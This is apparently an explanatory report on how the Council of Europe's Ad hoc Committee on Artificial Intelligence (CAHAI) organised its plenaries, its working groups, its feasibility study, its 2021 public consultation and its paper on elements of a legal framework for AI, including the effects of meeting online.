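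The new members slightly reduced the dominance of the EU, which the United Kingdom had left in January 2020, but did not extend the Bureau further east than Romania. Andorra's concern about costs had little practical effect, because the Bureau held all its remaining meetings online. A later CAI Bureau also had the larger size, with a Chair, a Vice-Chair and seven other members, according to a message from Hernández Ramos on the Council of Europe's CAI page.

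Russia still took part in some of the Bureau's work, much as the Czech Republic had recommended. Neznamov attended the November meeting for the item on public consultations, as co-chair of the working group responsible for them. In January 2021 the Bureau again invited the co-chairs of that group and of the policy group, according to the Council of Europe.

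## How did CAHAI turn meetings into agreed texts?

CAHAI used its plenaries to assign tasks, debate drafts and approve the results. Between meetings, working groups, outside experts and the secretariat did most of the drafting. Only the first of the six plenaries took place entirely in person.

| Plenary | Format | Main decision |
|---|---|---|
| 18–20 November 2019 | In person, Strasbourg | Elected the Bureau and started the surveys for the feasibility study |
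| 6–8 July 2020 | Online | Adopted the working groups' tasks and calendar |
| 15–17 December 2020 | Online | Adopted the feasibility study |
| 26 February 2021 | Online | Adopted the plan for the public consultation |
| 5–7 July 2021 | Online | Gave the working groups guidance on disputed points |
| 30 November–2 December 2021 | Online or hybrid | Adopted the possible elements of a legal framework |

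Before CAHAI held its postponed March plenary in July 2020, the Secretary General and the chair of the Committee of Ministers wrote to all the Council's committees, urging them to keep working through videoconferences and written procedures. According to the Council of Europe's report on the July plenary, the ordinary rules still applied. The secretariat had to give every delegation access to all the papers, and a committee that wanted to depart from the rules had to inform the ministers.

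CAHAI added the one-day plenary in February 2021 because the December agenda had left less than an hour and a half for the public consultation.

The Council of Europe's *Rapport de réunion abrégé et liste des décisions* (2021) describes the last plenary as a videoconference on its cover but as a hybrid meeting in its text. Probably a few people attended in Strasbourg and the rest by video.

### The working groups

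CAHAI had three working groups, whose meeting dates are on the Council of Europe's CAHAI page.

| Group | Main task | Co-chairs | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy Development Group (PDG) | Draft the feasibility study, then work on impact assessment and AI in the public sector | Wolfgang Teves (Germany), Zoltán Turbék (Hungary) | 21–22 September and 15–16 October 2020; 21–22 January, 18–19 March, 27 May and 11–12 October 2021 |
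| Consultations and Outreach Group (COG) | Plan the public consultation and review the results | Andrey Neznamov (Russia), Victoria Alsina (Spain) | 5–6 October and 5–6 November 2020; 22–23 June 2021 |
| Legal Frameworks Group (LFG) | Propose elements of a legal framework | Peggy Valcke (Belgium), Riccardo Villa (Italy) | 10–11 February, 8–9 April, 31 May–1 June, 20–21 September and 2–3 November 2021 |

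Member states could designate up to 20 experts for each group. Participants and observers could also join if they were interested and prepared to contribute. The Council of Europe's *Terms of reference of the Policy Development Group (CAHAI-PDG)* (2020) set no limit on their number, so they could outnumber member states, as they did at the PDG's first meeting. Experts from 15 member states attended, not counting CAHAI's Chair, along with representatives of 27 non-voting states and organisations, including Canada, the OECD, Facebook and Access Now.

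The PDG chose its co-chairs unanimously. The LFG had three candidates for two places, and Mia Spolander of Finland was unsuccessful, according to the Council of Europe's *List of Decisions and Abridged Report* (2021). Alsina left COG in 2021 to become a minister in the Catalan government.

COG had the hardest start. The Council of Europe's *Terms of reference of the Consultations and Outreach Group (CAHAI-COG)* (2020) required it to deliver, by September 2020, a list of people and organisations to consult, but it did not meet until October. Unlike Teves and Valcke, neither of its co-chairs sat on the Bureau.

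### How CAHAI wrote the feasibility study

The work began with three background studies by outside experts, who presented them at the July 2020 plenary. Catelijne Muller wrote about AI's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. She wanted CAHAI to start with "Question Zero", which is whether people want a particular risky application at all. Alessandro Mantelero, of the Polytechnic University of Turin, examined binding international instruments. He recommended a new binding instrument with common principles, supported by non-binding rules for particular sectors. Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena, of ETH Zurich, reviewed ethical guidelines and found broad agreement on principles such as transparency and privacy, but only just over half of the documents mentioned human rights.

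The secretariat also collected information from the delegations through an online questionnaire, which it opened in December 2019. In July 2020 it added questions, two of them about COVID-19. CAHAI had the analysis of the answers when it discussed two chapters of the study in December 2020, but it accepted comments and new answers until 17 January 2021, a month after it had adopted the study.

At the July plenary, delegates went through the study's planned contents topic by topic and settled little. Germany wanted common definitions, while Belgium thought a strict definition of AI was unnecessary. The Netherlands preferred to strengthen existing supervisory bodies rather than create new ones. After a debate on how to enforce a framework, the Chair concluded that the report would note the differing opinions and that the PDG should explore the issue and reach consensus.

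At its first meeting, on 21 and 22 September, the PDG polled participants on which chapters they wanted to work on and formed a sub-group for each chapter it was drafting itself. Two leaders co-ordinated each sub-group, and first drafts were due before the next meeting, about three weeks later. The secretariat took on the chapter about the Council's own work and the first version of the chapter on scope, according to the Council of Europe's report on the meeting.

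The PDG decided that it did not need to spend time on defining AI and that any definition should focus on AI's effects rather than the technology. One delegation had argued that the Council's biomedicine convention worked well without defining biomedicine, and several others had agreed. Another had suggested a minimal definition. The PDG found it harder to agree on whether a new treaty was needed. Most supported Mantelero's approach, but a few delegations thought existing treaties might be enough and wanted the study to identify gaps in them.

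Observer organisations could help draft texts rather than only comment on finished ones, although member and observer states led the sub-groups. Homo Digitalis, for example, took part in drafting chapter 3 on opportunities and risks, chapter 7 on the main elements of a framework and chapter 8 on the legal options. Its co-founder Eleftherios Chelioudakis represented it in the PDG, and it published its proposals. It later praised the drafting of chapter 8, which it had helped to write. It is unclear how much of Homo Digitalis's wording survived.

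By early November the PDG's members had commented on a full draft of the study, and the co-chairs were preparing a new version for the rest of CAHAI. The Bureau discussed the study on 23 November. The Chair asked for a compilation of all the comments and wanted delegations to have the new version well before the plenary (Council of Europe, 2020).

In December CAHAI scheduled eight hours over two days for the study's ten chapters. The chapter on opportunities and risks had the longest slot, at 75 minutes. The shortest, at 20 minutes, was for a chapter on the findings of public consultations, although the main consultation had not yet begun. A PDG co-chair or the secretariat presented each chapter, and then members, participants and observers commented. CAHAI agreed on a consolidated text and adopted the study unanimously on 17 December, according to the Council of Europe's shorter report on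 the meeting.

CAHAI went from the PDG's first meeting to an agreed study in under three months, partly by leaving difficult questions, such as the definition of AI, to the LFG. The drafting also shaped the result, as the PDG and the plenary kept Mantelero's combination of binding and non-binding instruments largely intact despite some states' doubts.

### The public consultation of 2021

COG initially had ambitious plans for consulting people outside government. According to the Council of Europe's *The CAHAI COG held its first meeting* (2020), the group discussed how to include industry, academia, civil society, human rights institutions and citizens, among others. By November 2020 it had identified about 40 possible consultation methods. Members discussed national co-ordinators, efforts to reach marginalised groups, and trial consultations in one large and one small country. Francesca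 Fanucci, who represented the Conference of INGOs and had no vote, led the work on whom to consult.

The secretariat wanted something much smaller, and advised COG to offer the plenary one or two clear options and to start with the organisations already in CAHAI. When the co-chairs asked for an extra meeting, the secretariat said it lacked the money, staff and time to support one. It also declined to provide secretarial support to the members writing guidance for national consultations, according to the Council of Europe's report on COG's November meeting.

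COG's approach might have reached people who had never heard of CAHAI, but would have been difficult to carry out. The LFG was due to finish its work in October 2021, so it needed the results by the summer. Antoine Vergne, a consultation specialist from Missions Publiques, told COG that the timetable was feasible but that preparation could take longer than the consultations themselves.

According to the Council of Europe, the PDG's co-chairs drafted the questionnaire in January 2021, and Thomas Schneider of the Bureau presented the overall plan in February. The Council of Europe's *CAHAI Multi-stakeholder Consultation* describes a single international questionnaire for everyone, starting with CAHAI's own members, participants and observers. CAHAI adopted the plan, although one delegation disagreed with the wording of question 40.

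The consultation opened on 30 March. CADE's *Council of Europe’s Ad hoc Committee on AI launches multistakeholder consultation* (2021), a news item from a civil society project, gave 29 April as the closing date. A message that the Council of Europe circulated about the launch told recipients to answer for their authority or organisation and not as individuals, so citizens could take part only through an organisation.

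CAHAI received 260 replies, which filled three files of more than 500 pages each. State-based respondents sent 49 of them, or about 19%. Other respondents included civil society groups, companies, universities and technical organisations. The secretariat analysed the replies with a team led by Marc-Antoine Dilhac, an AI ethics researcher who had earlier advised COG.

Many respondents supported binding rules, particularly for high-risk uses, and considered self-regulation insufficient. They were most concerned about facial recognition and the scoring of individuals, but there was no clear majority for or against banning facial recognition. Respondents also often wanted to require developers or deployers to show that their systems did not harm people, according to the Council of Europe's report on COG's June meeting. These results are weak evidence of wider public opinion because the respondents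 chose to take part and CAHAI had begun with organisations it already knew.

The results also reached the LFG late. When COG discussed the analysis on 22 and 23 June, the LFG had already held three of its five meetings and examined a first set of "model provisions". Neznamov stressed that the analysis was not binding. In July the plenary told the LFG and PDG to take the results into account, and one delegation asked for a nuanced reading of them, according to the Council of Europe's *Rapport de réunion abrégé et liste des décisions* (2021).

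Any effect of the consultation is hard to identify. Respondents ranked human dignity as the most important principle to address, but the feasibility study already included it. Their views on who should have to prove harm or safety did not settle the LFG's argument on this question.

### The possible elements of a legal framework

In February 2021 the LFG created seven sub-groups, on subjects including discrimination, liability and "red lines" that AI should not cross. Their work went into the model provisions, which showed what a future treaty might look like. The secretariat then used this work to draft a paper on possible elements of a legal framework, with input from the LFG's co-chairs and scientific expert.

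In May 2021 the Council's foreign ministers gave priority to a legal framework, possibly a binding instrument covering all sectors. But CAHAI was not to negotiate that instrument. Strojin told the LFG in September that its paper could only be a "grocery list" of elements for the ministers to consider. This made agreement easier, because delegates could include a subject without agreeing on the exact rule.

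The main disagreements came up at the LFG's first meeting, the July plenary and the LFG's September meeting.

| Issue | Disagreement | Position by September 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Technology with both civilian and military uses | Whether to exclude it completely or cover its civilian uses | Unresolved at the July plenary |
| Research on AI | No majority for any approach | The plenary thought it might be prudent to leave it out of a binding instrument |
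| Civil liability | Whether to leave it to national law or create common rules | The LFG kept the wording open |
| Bans and moratoria | Whether "red lines" were a key task or should depend on circumstances | The LFG preferred criteria for a ban to examples of systems |
| Low-risk systems | Whether safeguards should apply only to high-risk uses | The LFG wanted minimum safeguards for all systems and specific provisions for high-risk ones |

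The LFG's conclusions on low-risk systems were not entirely consistent. In September it also agreed that a framework should cover only applications that pose a risk to human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The two positions are consistent only if, as several members argued, every application carries some risk.

The LFG settled other points by weakening or broadening the language. States would "designate" supervisory authorities instead of establishing them, since suitable ones might already exist. A future committee of the parties would "support" the treaty's application rather than "oversee" it. The LFG also looked for wording to "recommend" bans on applications but only "consider" them for research and development, according to the Council of Europe's report on the meeting.

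Members had until 8 October to send written comments. The secretariat added the PDG's work on impact assessment to the paper, and the LFG discussed the revised version in November. CAHAI then adopted it unanimously at its last plenary. According to the Council of Europe's *The CAHAI held its 6th and final plenary meeting*, the paper outlines elements that could go into binding or non-binding instruments.

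Russia joined the consensus but attached a statement that it wanted chapters XII and XIII interpreted in line with the first eleven, and that it saw no evident need for a separate instrument on AI in the public sector. Both chapters were added after the LFG's September draft, which ended at chapter XI.

### Written procedures, languages and publication

CAHAI also took some decisions outside its meetings. Its report on the July 2020 plenary would become final unless delegations sent factual corrections within a week of receiving it in English and French. The Bureau had recently advised against treating silence as consent, but doing so was less risky for a meeting report than for a policy text. From December 2020, the plenary adopted a short report before each meeting closed.

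CAHAI agreed on another written procedure in February 2021, for when the Committee of Ministers asked for its opinion. The secretariat would draft a reply and send it to the Chair, and members would then approve it in writing, according to the Council of Europe's report on the February plenary.

From December 2020 onwards, the only closed sessions on the plenary agendas were hearings of applicants for observer status. At the July 2021 hearing, CAHAI unanimously admitted all five applicants, including Global Partners Digital and the Partnership on AI.

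English was more important than French in the detailed work, but it is unclear whether the working groups ever used only English. The participant list for the PDG's first meeting includes two interpreters, and several LFG and PDG reports exist in French. But the consultation replies and their analysis were available only in English when the plenary discussed them.

CAHAI published its agendas, its meeting reports, the draft feasibility study and the compilation of comments on that draft. It restricted access to the LFG's September draft and to the paper from which the PDG began drafting. It kept the questionnaire analysis private until February 2021. At its last plenary, it decided to pass the working groups' papers to its successor, CAI, but not to open them to the public. Documents that were already public were to stay online where possible.

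### What changed when CAHAI worked online

Online meetings let CAHAI work quickly and include more people. The PDG and COG held four two-day meetings in under seven weeks in autumn 2020. If the meetings had been in person, the Council would have paid only for the co-chairs to attend, and everyone else would have relied on their own institutions for funding. That cost would have mattered most to small organisations such as Homo Digitalis.

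Working online did not solve the staff shortage, as COG found when it asked for another meeting. Technical problems also delayed Together Against Cybercrime's hearing by five months. COG had heard advice to combine online and in-person consultations, but it preferred digital methods because of the pandemic and the short timetable.

The effect on negotiations is harder to judge. Delegates could still send comments and hold separate calls, but they had fewer chances to resolve disagreements informally in person. Meeting reports would not normally mention such conversations, so comparing them with the report of the 2019 plenary would not reveal much. CAHAI adopted both of its main texts unanimously, although it had left several of the most difficult questions open.
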